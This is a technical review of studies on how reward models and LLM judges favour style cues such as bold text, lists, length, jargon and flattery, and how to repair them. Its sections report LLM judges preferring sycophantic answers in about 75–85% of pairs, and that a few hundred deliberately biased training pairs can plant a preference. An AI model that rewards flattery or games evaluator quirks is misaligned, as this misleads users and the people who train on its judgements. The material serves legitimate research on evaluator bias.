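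GPT-4 supplied the labels for UltraFeedback but showed weaker formatting preferences there than on AlpacaEval. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4 first rated each answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and those ratings then decided the preference. Asking for specific qualities may well reduce the influence of style, but the two datasets also contain different prompts and answers from different models, so the rating method may not be responsible.

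None of the four datasets consists of matched pairs. Stronger models may use more bold text and also write better answers, which would make bold text more common among preferred answers even if nobody cared about it. Longer answers have more room for lists and links, and preferred answers were longer in every dataset. Human preferences also vary with the people and the task. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored how strongly annotators' choices favour various traits, with zero meaning no preference. Bold and italic text scored 0.17 in the MultiPref dataset, 0.08 in arena data and 0.01 in the PRISM dataset. Verbosity scored higher in all three, at 0.34, 0.16 and 0.26, so length may account for some of the apparent preference for formatting.

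In FsfairX's training data, bold text, lists, links and affirmative openings are more common in preferred answers, while emojis and exclamation marks are less common. FsfairX's own preferences run in the same direction on all six cues. The gaps in the data are often tiny, such as 0.49% against 0.61% for emojis, yet FsfairX chose the version without the emoji 85% of the time. A small but consistent association may be enough to produce a lopsided win rate.

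Other models fit this account less well. The pairwise model favours emojis and exclamation marks, although it probably learned from the same data as FsfairX. Zephyr's preference for links is consistent with its training data, UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues say the same of its preference for exclamation marks, which it favoured in 72% of pairs, but UltraFeedback's preferred answers contain them less often than its unpreferred ones. Zephyr also preferred the plain version to the bold one in 62.5% of pairs, although bold text is slightly more common in the dataset's preferred answers. Measuring how far the data cause such preferences requires changing the data while holding the rest of the training constant. Zhang and colleagues did this in a separate experiment by adding a few hundred biased pairs.

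## How a few biased examples distort a reward model

In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained several Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, varying only the number of biased preference pairs in the training data. Mixing about 500 biased pairs into 71,600 ordinary ones raised the cue win rate for bold text from 57.5% to 88.0%.

### Adding the biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues took the ordinary pairs from UltraFeedback, choosing those whose GPT-4 scores differed by more than 1.0 and leaving out any that contained bold text or lists. They made the biased pairs as in the six-cue test, by deleting a cue from an answer that had it, and always labelled the version with the cue as better.

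The reported shares correspond to about 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 added pairs. The table gives cue win rates in per cent. Each model received biased pairs for only one cue.

| Biased pairs added | Share of the ordinary data | Bold | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | not reported | 79.5 |

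They also trained a model on 500 biased pairs for bold text and 1,000 for lists. They used more list pairs because the preference for bold text tended to dominate when the numbers were equal. The model scored 83.0% for bold text and 80.0% for lists.

The first 100 list pairs produced most of the increase for lists, and later ones added little. The first 100 bold pairs raised the rate for bold text by only 3.5 points, which could be chance with 200 test pairs. Most of the rise for bold text came between 250 and 500 pairs. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, so it is uncertain how the effect grows with the number of pairs. But the rises at 500 pairs, 30.5 points for bold text and 26.5 for lists, are too large to be sampling error in the test.

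Zhang and colleagues made the test pairs the same way as the biased training pairs, which may have inflated the results for lists. If deleting the numbers left stray line breaks or fragments, a reward model could have learned to penalise those and scored well on the test without learning much about lists.

If 500 pairs can move a cue win rate by 30 points, as they did in this experiment, Park and colleagues' 8,504 new pairs could easily have caused the shifts in OffsetBias-RM's formatting preferences.

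### Why a few hundred pairs are enough

Suppose that a reward model adds a bonus $b$ to any answer with bold text. If the preferred answer in a training pair is bold and the other is plain, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(c + b),$$

where $c$ is how much higher the model scores the preferred answer's content. In an ordinary pair, the model can reduce the loss by judging content better, which raises $c$. In a matched pair, the content is the same and $c$ is zero. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(b)$, and the model can reduce it only by rewarding the cue. It falls from 0.69 with no bonus to 0.47 with a bonus of 0.5 and 0.13 with a bonus of 2.

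The ordinary pairs don't limit the bonus $b$, because they contain no bold text and their loss doesn't depend on it. The biased pairs don't limit it either, because the bold version is preferred in all of them. If the bold version were preferred in only a share $p$ of the matched pairs and the plain one in the rest, the loss would be lowest at $b = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which is 0.85 when $p$ is 70%. When the bold version is always preferred, the loss keeps falling as $b$ increases, so the bonus grows until training stops. Zhang and colleagues trained for one pass through the data in batches of 128 pairs, so 500 biased pairs came to nearly one per batch on average.

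The model scores the bold version higher 88% of the time. Even a tiny bonus for bold can produce a high cue win rate, so the 88% doesn't measure how much better a plain answer must be to beat the bold one.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, tested a much less consistent signal. In one condition, they inserted "Yes, you are right." into one answer in 80% of the pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, choosing the preferred answer 70% of the time. A standard Bradley-Terry model trained on this data picked the better answer in 86.4% of unaltered test pairs. When the researchers added the phrase to the worse answers, its accuracy fell to 79.7%.

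When they reversed the association, giving the phrase to the preferred answer only 30% of the time, the model learned to penalise the phrase. Adding it to the worse answers then raised accuracy from 82.3% to 90.7%. With an even split, adding it barely changed accuracy, from 86.3% to 85.3%. The size of these effects is hard to compare with the results for bold text, since the answers in these test pairs also differed in quality.

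### From the reward model to the assistant

Zhang and colleagues next used their reward models to select answers and train models. They first tested best-of-n sampling with answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct. As the number of candidates grew, the share of answers chosen by the reward model trained on both kinds of biased pair rose from 42.8% to 51.9% for those with bold text and from 57.1% to 64.4% for those with lists.

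These are modest rises for a reward model that preferred the cue in at least 80% of matched pairs. If every answer had a 42.8% chance of containing bold text, always choosing a bold answer when one was available would raise the share to 67% with only two candidates. The actual maximum is lower because some prompts rarely produce bold text. Still, the result suggests that differences in content often outweighed the bonus. The shares also rose with the reward model trained without biased pairs, so the added pairs didn't cause all of the increase.

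A reward model can be used to train an assistant as well as to select among its answers. The researchers did this with what they call offline DPO. They sampled five answers to each prompt from the starting model, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the assistant with DPO to prefer the best. When they started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, both bold text and lists became more common with every reward model they tried, including the one trained without biased pairs.

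The next experiment used a starting model that almost never used bold text, and compared offline DPO with two online methods, which score new answers as the assistant changes. Iterative DPO divides the prompts into three sets and samples fresh answers from the latest assistant for each set. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, generates and scores answers throughout training. All three methods used the reward model trained on both kinds of biased pair. The table gives the percentage of answers with each cue and two measures of performance. AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge to compare answers with a reference model's and corrects for length, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

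| Assistant | Bold | List | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37 | 26.96 | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.42 | 79.4 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.76 | 73.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.06 | 80.5 |

Bold text became about 73 times as common as in the starting model after iterative DPO, and about 11 times as common after offline DPO. Both methods used the same number of scored answers, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The first round of iterative DPO used a third of the prompts and produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did with all of them.

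A better explanation is that a reward model can favour bold text only when some of the sampled answers contain it. If 0.37% of answers contain bold text, only about 2% of prompts will have a bold answer among five samples. Offline DPO draws all its samples at this starting rate. Once the assistant uses bold text in 4.2% of answers, about 19% of prompts will have at least one bold answer, so the bonus can affect roughly ten times as many prompts in the next round of iterative DPO. These figures assume that bold text is equally likely on every prompt, which overstates the number of prompts with a bold answer. The explanation also fits lists, because at their starting rate of 27%, about 79% of prompts would already have a list among five samples, and iterative DPO gained much less over offline DPO for lists than for bold text.

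The methods also differ in how far the assistant can drift from its starting model. Zhang and colleagues replaced DPO's reference model after each round of iterative DPO, so the assistant could drift further in three rounds than in one. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of replacing the reference model from the effect of using fresh samples.

The table also doesn't show how much formatting the biased pairs added, because it has no assistant trained with a clean reward model. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues list an assistant that Dong and colleagues trained from the same starting model by iterative DPO. Its reward model was trained on more preference data, with no deliberately biased pairs, yet 41.5% of the assistant's answers contained bold text and 48.74% contained lists. Ordinary preference data can evidently produce as much formatting as the contaminated reward model did.

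The AlpacaEval scores rose along with the formatting, and iterative DPO more than tripled the starting model's win rate. Some of this gain may be real improvement, but the judge may also have rewarded formatting that the assistant learned from the reward model. The judge is a GPT-4 model, GPT-4 Turbo favoured both cues in the six-cue test, and the length correction doesn't remove a preference for formatting.

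### A reward model with separate heads for quality and style

To reduce the distortion, Zhang and colleagues adapted a method that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, had developed for answer length. The reward model has two outputs. One, $r^A$, is meant to measure quality, and the other, $r^D$, is meant to absorb the style cue. During training, their sum predicts which answer is preferred:

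$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\log\sigma\big(r^A(x,y_c) + r^D(x,y_c) - r^A(x,y_r) - r^D(x,y_r)\big).$$

This loss alone doesn't determine which head rewards the cue. If bold text adds 0.5 to the sum, the bonus can sit in either head or be split between them. A second loss settles the matter:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = \big|\rho(r^A, \#p)\big| - \rho(r^D, \#p).$$

Here $\#p$ counts the cue in each answer, for example the number of bold words, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across a batch. The correlation loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head's output is uncorrelated with the count and the style head's output is perfectly correlated with it. Moving the 0.5 bonus from the quality head to the style head therefore lowers the correlation loss and leaves the ranking loss unchanged. Training minimises the ranking loss plus $\lambda$ times the correlation loss, which the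 researchers compute separately for preferred and rejected answers.

After training, the developer should discard the style head and use only the quality head. *ODIN* likewise keeps the quality head and discards the length head. Zhang and colleagues write that they used only $r^D$, the style head, for evaluation, but this is almost certainly a slip for $r^A$, the quality head. Training pushes $r^D$ to rise with the amount of bold text, so it should prefer nearly every bold version and judge quality badly. The published results instead show good accuracy and almost no preference for the cues.

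Every answer has a length, but only about 3% of UltraFeedback answers contain bold text. A batch of 128 answers would include about four with bold text, so the correlation between bold text and score would depend almost entirely on the scores of those four. If a batch contains none, the correlation is undefined. Zhang and colleagues therefore reordered the data to group pairs by whether they contained the cue, and skipped the correlation loss in batches without it.

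The next table compares the repaired models with an unrepaired one and with a model trained after deleting every pair that contained a formatted answer. The last four columns give accuracy on RewardBench. The researchers had removed test pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list, so a preference for that formatting could not affect accuracy.

| Training | λ | Bold | List | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
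|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Bold repair | 0.1 | 56.0 | – | 84.2 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| Bold repair, reordered | 0.1 | 54.5 | – | 98.0 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| List repair | 0.1 | – | 57.0 | 98.4 | 71.6 | 82.9 | 88.9 |
| List repair, reordered | 0.1 | – | 54.0 | 98.4 | 72.9 | 83.6 | 89.4 |
| Both repairs, reordered | 0.2 | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |
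| Formatted answers deleted | – | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |

Without reordering, the repair for bold text worked but lowered accuracy by 14 points on Chat and 8 on Chat Hard. Reordering recovered nearly all of this loss. Lists are about ten times as common as bold text in UltraFeedback, and the list repair lowered accuracy only slightly at the same weight, even without reordering. At double the weight, it lowered accuracy on Chat Hard to 67.9%, and reordering again recovered most of the loss.

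Deleting formatted answers removed both preferences just as well, but it also removed 57% of the pairs, and accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points in every category. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller dataset. The deletion also changed the kind of data, since answers to questions that call for steps or options often contain lists. Deleting 57% of the pairs at random would have shown how much of the loss came from size alone.

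The deletion result also weakens one of their earlier conclusions. They took the 57.5% for bold text in the first experiment as evidence that removing formatted answers leaves a significant bias, but a similar procedure here gave 49.0%. With 200 test pairs, chance could explain the difference, so it is unclear whether any preference remained.

The unrepaired model had stronger preferences than the first experiment's contaminated model, which scored 83.0% and 80.0%. For this test, the researchers left UltraFeedback's own formatted answers in the training data, which probably contributed. They don't report a model trained on the formatted answers without the biased pairs, so their effects can't be separated.

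They also used a repaired reward model to rank eight assistants on AlpacaEval's prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first, two places higher than under the standard reward model, and Llama 3 70B ranked fifth, three places lower. Removing preferences for two cues can therefore change which assistants look best, though there is no independent standard of quality to test the new ranking against.

### Removing information about the cue

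A Pearson correlation of zero rules out only a linear relation between the reward and the number of cues. For example, a reward model could score responses with two bold phrases higher than those with none or ten, and the correlation could still be zero. Li and colleagues designed a fix that also covers nonlinear relations by making the cue hard to detect in the reward model's internal representation.

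For each pair, they subtract the internal representation of one answer from that of the other. A small classifier tries to tell from this difference, $\Delta h$, how the two answers differ in the style attribute. Its success gives an estimate of the mutual information between the representation and the attribute, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big].$$

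$B$ is the number of pairs in the batch, $b_i$ is the style label of pair $i$, and $q$ is the probability that the classifier gives to a label. The first term uses each pair's own label, and the second averages over the labels of the whole batch. With two equally common labels, a classifier that always gives the right one a probability of 90% produces an estimate of about 1.10, and one that gives each label 50% produces zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and adjusting the reward model to predict preferences while lowering $\hat{I}$.

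Li and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs added, following Zhang and colleagues' recipe. The cue win rate was 51.2% for bold text and 52.0% for lists. RewardBench accuracy was 93.0% on Chat, 80.1% on Chat Hard, 89.6% on Safety and 92.2% on Reasoning. The method scored higher than the two-head model in every category except Chat, including by 7.3 points on Chat Hard and 6.7 on Safety.

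The comparison doesn't establish that the new method is better. Li and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a newer model than the Llama 3 8B Instruct that Zhang and colleagues used. Their figures for the unrepaired, deletion and two-head models all match Zhang and colleagues' published results exactly, so Li and colleagues appear to have copied those figures instead of retraining the models from the newer base. The new method's higher accuracy could therefore come from its base model. On the cues, the two methods' win rates differ by a point or less, which is well within sampling error.

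### Tracing a preference to its training pairs

Developers usually don't know which training pairs have biased a reward model. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated the influence of each of 74,508 training pairs on a reward model built from Gemma 2 9B. They sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model and recorded how the loss on each pair varied together with the loss on the RM-Bench benchmark. From this they calculated how giving a pair more weight would affect results on questions where style favors the right answer and on questions where it favors the wrong one. They then reweighted the pairs to reduce the reliance on style and trained the model again. About 5% of pairs received negative weights, which they implemented by swapping the preferred and rejected answers.

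After the reweighting, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when the right answer had it. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The reweighting mostly acted on length. The weights correlated weakly with lists and headings, and these correlations nearly vanished among pairs of similar length.

The intervention also lowered accuracy on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, where the right answer helps and the wrong one refuses. When the right answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, since favouring shorter answers would also favour refusals. They found 2,112 such pairs, under 3% of the data, and an ablation confirmed that these pairs largely accounted for the fall. The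 weights they computed for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the reliance on style in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, which suggests that much of the problem lies in the data rather than in one model's training run.

Once developers have identified a bias, they can also add pairs that oppose it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes sets of 528 to 811 such pairs per reward model. In each pair, GPT-4o rewrote the worse answer to include the feature that the model wrongly favoured. These sets are about as large as the ones Zhang and colleagues used to create a bias.

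Outsiders can measure how much a proprietary LLM judge such as GPT-4 Turbo prefers bold text, but they can't inspect its training data, find the responsible examples or retrain it without them. They can only change the prompt, correct the verdicts afterwards or choose another judge. The same limits apply to a reward model whose developer keeps its weights and data private. Researchers could study an LLM judge with open weights and published training data in much the same way as these reward models.

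Trained preference models are easier to repair, but that doesn't make them less distorted, because a few hundred careless or malicious pairs can undo the repair. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether LLM judges are any less sensitive to such data, which would have meant adding the biased pairs to a general-purpose model's training data and then prompting that model as a judge.

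## Comparing both kinds of evaluator with human preferences

Zhang and colleagues had no human baseline for their matched pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected human votes on pairs of rewritten answers and compared them with the preferences of four reward models and three LLM judges. Both kinds of evaluator departed from human preferences, and they differed from each other most clearly over flattery. LLM judges chose the more agreeable answer in about 75 to 85% of pairs, while people and the reward models each chose it in about 50%.

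The experiment covered five features, which the paper illustrates with answers to a question about the health benefits of exercise. A longer answer spends more words on the same benefits, a structured one puts them in a numbered list, and a jargon-heavy one replaces "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis". A sycophantic answer begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", and a vague one replaces specific claims about fat and diabetes with broad ones like "supports health". Structure is strictly a style cue, but sycophancy and vagueness are borderline because endorsing a user's opinion or removing detail also changes what the answer tells the reader.

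The researchers took 100 one-sentence questions from Arena to study length, structure and jargon. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 78 questions about language-processing research from an existing dataset and generated 22 more. GPT-4o wrote all the answers.

### Rewriting each answer twice

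Deleting a cue can leave broken sentences. Having an LLM rewrite the whole answer avoids this, but the LLM tends to change other things as well. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) proposed comparing two rewrites with each other instead of a rewrite with the original.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a reward model favours lists. The researcher takes an answer in prose, asks an LLM to turn it into a list and change nothing else, and then asks the LLM to turn that list back into prose. The reward model scores the list and the second prose version, and the original drops out. If the LLM corrects spelling or smooths the wording whenever it rewrites, it has done so in both of the remaining versions, so those changes can't explain a difference in score. For one answer, the estimated effect of the cue is

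$$\delta = R(x, y^{+}) - R(x, y^{+-}),$$

where $y^{+}$ is the rewrite that adds the cue and $y^{+-}$ is the second rewrite, which removes it again. For an answer that already has the cue, the LLM removes it first and then restores it. The average of $\delta$ over many answers is the estimate for the reward model.

To show why a single rewrite misleads, Reber and colleagues tested a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, then scored the reviews with FsfairX, the Bradley-Terry model from the six-cue test. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe" and scored −7.6. When told to make it start with a consonant, GPT-4o also corrected the typos, writing "Great to see some", and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. A second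 rewrite restored the vowel, giving "It was great to see some", and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. As the researchers increased the share of misspelled words, the single-rewrite estimate fell further below zero while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on its direction, and they must add to the reward separately from the cue. The first assumption may not fully hold for lists. An LLM that turns prose into a list may drop the words that connect one point to the next, and it then has to invent new ones when it turns the list back into prose. The method then compares a list with prose reconstructed from a list, which may be worse than text originally written as prose.

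Bharadwaj and colleagues also used the method in only one direction, with GPT-4o always adding the feature first and then removing it. The plain version had therefore been rewritten once more than the version with the feature, so any damage that builds up with each rewrite would count against it. Starting half the pairs from answers that already had the feature would have balanced this. The proof also concerns average scores, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues counted which version won. Random side effects can cancel out in an average score and still decide individual pairs.

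The paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the instruction for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, because people preferred one version in nine pairs out of ten. Such a strong preference would be very unlikely if GPT-4o had followed the printed instruction, since both versions would have kept their lists.

### Skew and miscalibration

For each pair, three people chose the better version or called a tie, and the majority decided the human verdict. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the evaluator prefers the version with the feature in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. The two measures are

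$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|.$$

*Skew* is the cue win rate, except that a tie would count as zero instead of half. *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs on which the evaluator and the majority disagree. (In statistics, calibration usually refers to whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, which is a different matter.)

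Suppose people prefer the list in 18 of 20 pairs, and a reward model also prefers it in 18 but disagrees with people on two pairs. The model's skew is 90%, far from an even split, but its miscalibration is only 10%. Now suppose people and the model each prefer the flattering answer in 10 of 20 pairs, but never in the same ones. The model's skew is 50%, which passes the even-split test and matches the human baseline, yet its miscalibration is 100%. Miscalibration can't be smaller than the gap between the model's skew and the human skew, but it can be much larger.

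### Results for the five features

The four reward models have between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Two are based on Gemma 2 and two on Llama 3, and their developers trained all four on the same Skywork collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. The LLM judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to choose the better response or declare a tie. Their prompt listed no criteria, and they gave their verdict before their justification.

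The next table gives the averages for the reward models.

| Feature | People prefer the version with it | Reward models prefer it | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | under 44% |
| Structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly less than people | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | under a third | about 61% | over 50% |

The human figure for vagueness and the miscalibration for length can be calculated from the paper's averages over all five features. The paper also gives the miscalibration for structure as about 15%. The percentages match counts that exclude pairs without a clear human majority. For example, the 33.7% for length is 30 of 89 pairs.

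If an unbiased evaluator should choose each version half the time, the reward models do worst on structure and best on jargon. Comparing them with people reverses that ranking. People chose the structured version as often as the reward models did, but they rejected jargon in four out of five pairs, while the reward models chose it close to half the time.

A reward model can have low miscalibration on structure without being able to tell when a list helps. If people prefer the list in 89.5% of pairs, a rule that always picks the list disagrees with them in only 10.5%, which is better than the reward models did. A rule that always rejects jargon would have disagreed with people in 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models disagreed in more than half. That is no better than chance, since an evaluator that picked the jargon version at random in 47.5% of pairs would disagree with people about 49%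 of the time.

The LLM judges also chose the version with the feature more often than people did, and they were most miscalibrated on length and vagueness. On sycophancy, the 25-to-35-point gap in skew means they disagreed with the human majority on at least a quarter of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues do not say whether they showed the judges each pair in both orders, so position effects may have affected these rates.

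The result on sycophancy resembles the one for affirmative openings such as "Sure", which GPT-4 Turbo favoured and three of the four scalar models penalised. The parallel is loose, since "Sure" agrees to do a task, while these rewrites endorse an opinion. GPT-4o's instructions were to validate the user's perspective and mirror the user's language without going over the top. LLM judges are chat assistants, and training them to please users may also make them favour answers that please users. The experiment can't test this explanation, because the judges and the reward models differ in too many other ways.

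The human baseline for sycophancy may also be too low, because the raters were paid participants reading someone else's opinion about modern art. A user who holds that opinion might enjoy the agreement more.

A reward model with a near-human rate in this test may still be swayed by a user's mistakes. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added a user's suggested answer to the prompt ("I think the answer is…") and counted how often a reward model that had been right switched to a wrong suggestion. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama switched on 11.7% of questions in one test set and 51.0% in another, a multiple-choice version of the mathematics test GSM8K. An AllenAI Llama model of the same size ranged from 26.5% to 75.6%. The study then tried to remove the direction in each model's internal representation that separates agreement from disagreement. For the AllenAI model, this lowered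 the rate from 50.0% to 36.2% on the knowledge test MMLU but raised it from 75.6% to 88.7% on GSM8K.

The reward models in the comparison already have successors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), published a month after the study, introduced eight models with at most 8 billion parameters and a dataset of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. It reports leading results on seven benchmarks, including for resistance to style biases. The percentages in the table may therefore overstate the distortion in newer models.

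### How much the human votes can support

Each human verdict is based on three votes. The paper's appendix reports the voters' agreement rate, in which a unanimous pair counts as 1 and a two-to-one pair counts as two thirds. If the agreement rate is $A$, the share of unanimous pairs is $3A-2$.

| Feature | Pairs with a clear majority | Agreement rate | Implied share unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 89 | 71.9% | 16% |
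| Sycophancy | 85 | 74.1% | 22% |
| Jargon | 91 | 77.3% | 32% |
| Structure | 95 | 80.7% | 42% |
| Vagueness | 98 | 85.7% | 57% |

If three people voted by flipping coins, they would be unanimous 25% of the time, for an agreement rate of 75%. The voters agreed no more than that on length and sycophancy. A second panel of three might well have reversed many of their verdicts, so even an evaluator with perfectly human taste would have had high miscalibration on both features. The reward models' 40.6% miscalibration on sycophancy is therefore weak evidence about the models themselves.

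The skews are more reliable, because errors on individual pairs partly average out. With about 90 pairs, the human rate for length has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 10 points, and the reward models' rate was 26 points higher. The LLM judges also exceeded the human rate for sycophancy by more than sampling error in the human votes can explain.

Taking a majority of three somewhat exaggerates human preferences. If 70% of readers prefer the list in each pair, the list wins a three-person vote with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 \approx 0.78$. The human rate for structure is therefore probably higher than the share of individual votes for the structured version. When human and reward model rates are compared, this partly offsets the exaggeration from counting even small differences in reward model scores as full preferences.

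Agreement is highest for vagueness, but the voters were three of the paper's authors, because the questions required expertise that ordinary participants lacked. They knew what the experiment was about and could probably recognise the vague versions. Their preference for the specific version is still easy to defend, because GPT-4o was instructed to make the vague one touch on many aspects "without providing enough detail about them". An evaluator that picks such an answer has misjudged its content, which is a more serious fault than favouring lists.

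For each of the other four features, the voters were 300 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, recruited through the platform Prolific. All had passed a test for AI-related tasks and had to justify each choice in writing. People who vote this carefully may be less influenced by presentation than ordinary chat users, but a 90% preference for structure could still partly be a response to how the answers looked.

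Collecting more votes doesn't settle what the standard should be. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which draws on over 100,000 human comparisons of chat models, found that people favor substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that a model trained on the pooled votes still learns sycophancy. It also found that predictions of people's preferences level off at 66% accuracy, which suggests that much of the disagreement between an evaluator and any particular set of votes is unavoidable.

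### What the training data can explain

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the reward models' preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. For each feature, they counted the pairs in which only the chosen answer or only the rejected answer had it. For length, they treated the longer answer as having the feature.

| Feature | Only the chosen answer has it | Only the rejected answer has it | Share chosen when only one has it |
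|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 44.6% | 51.6% | 46% |
| Structure | 17.3% | 9.1% | 65.5% |
| Jargon | 16.8% | 14.1% | 54.4% |
| Sycophancy | 2.7% | 3.0% | 47% |
| Vagueness | 2.1% | 45.8% | 4% |

They argue that reward models exaggerate small imbalances like these. The result for structure is consistent with that, since a 65.5% preference in the data became an 89.5% preference in the reward models on the rewritten pairs, though people's preference on those pairs was just as strong. The argument doesn't explain the results for length and vagueness. In the data, the longer answer lost slightly more often than it won and the vague answer almost always lost, yet the reward models favoured both features. Those preferences must have another source, perhaps the underlying language models or some quality that usually accompanies length and breadth.

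The vagueness count is also suspect. GPT-4o labelled the answers for structure, jargon and vagueness, using prompts that marked one answer as "Chosen" and the other as "Rejected". This may have made GPT-4o more likely to label the rejected answer vague.

The paper describes the chosen answers as human choices, but people labelled only about 17% of the 80,000 pairs. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which introduced the collection, lists 7,221 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2 and 6,709 from WildGuardMix. The collection also contains four fully synthetic datasets and the OffsetBias pairs, which Park and colleagues built to counter biases such as the preference for length. These pairs may help explain why longer answers tended to lose.

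Bharadwaj and colleagues next measured how strongly each feature correlates with preferences on the rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. If a feature is either present or absent and the two versions appear in random order, a correlation of $r$ means that the evaluator chooses the version with the feature a fraction $(1+r)/2$ of the time. The averages are then equivalent to the reward model choosing that version 68% of the time and people choosing it 44% of the time. The average for people combines a preference for structure with a dislike of jargon.

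The correlations for length were +0.67 for the model and −0.09 for people. The reward models' average skew of 60.1% would correspond to a correlation of only about +0.20 by the same formula. Length is a count of tokens, so its correlation also depends on how much longer one version is and can't serve as a second estimate of skew.

The researchers set the feature themselves in the rewritten pairs, so a correlation between the feature and the model's choices is reasonable evidence that the feature, or a side effect of adding it, influenced those choices. A correlation in the training data, such as the one in Zhang and colleagues' counts of cues, is much weaker evidence. Only retraining on altered data can show that a model learned a preference from the training data.

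### Adding counterexamples to the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models to try to repair them, using a method called *counterfactual data augmentation*. They started with training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the feature, and the new pair paired this rewrite with the original chosen answer, which remained the preferred one. They fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, about as many as Zhang and colleagues had needed to create a preference for lists or bold text. For structure and jargon, they also included 250 ordinary examples from Arena.

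Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap in skew between the reward models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
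| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The whole improvement in average miscalibration comes from vagueness and jargon. The changes for the other three features are small enough to be due to chance, and together they add up to a slight increase. The gains may be partly specific to GPT-4o's writing, because GPT-4o wrote the vague and jargon-filled answers in both the new training pairs and the test.

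This repair was poorly suited to structure and sycophancy, because the reward models did not favor either feature more than people did. The version with the feature loses in every new pair, so training keeps lowering the bonus for that feature, even below zero, just as it would keep raising the bonus if that version always won. As a result, the reward models ended up favoring both features less often than people did.

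The researchers therefore left both features out when they trained on several at once, pooling 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. The skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to just over 23% for jargon, and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness. The skew for jargon is now close to the human rate of 20.9%, while the skew for length is still 11 points above its human rate. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9% on average.

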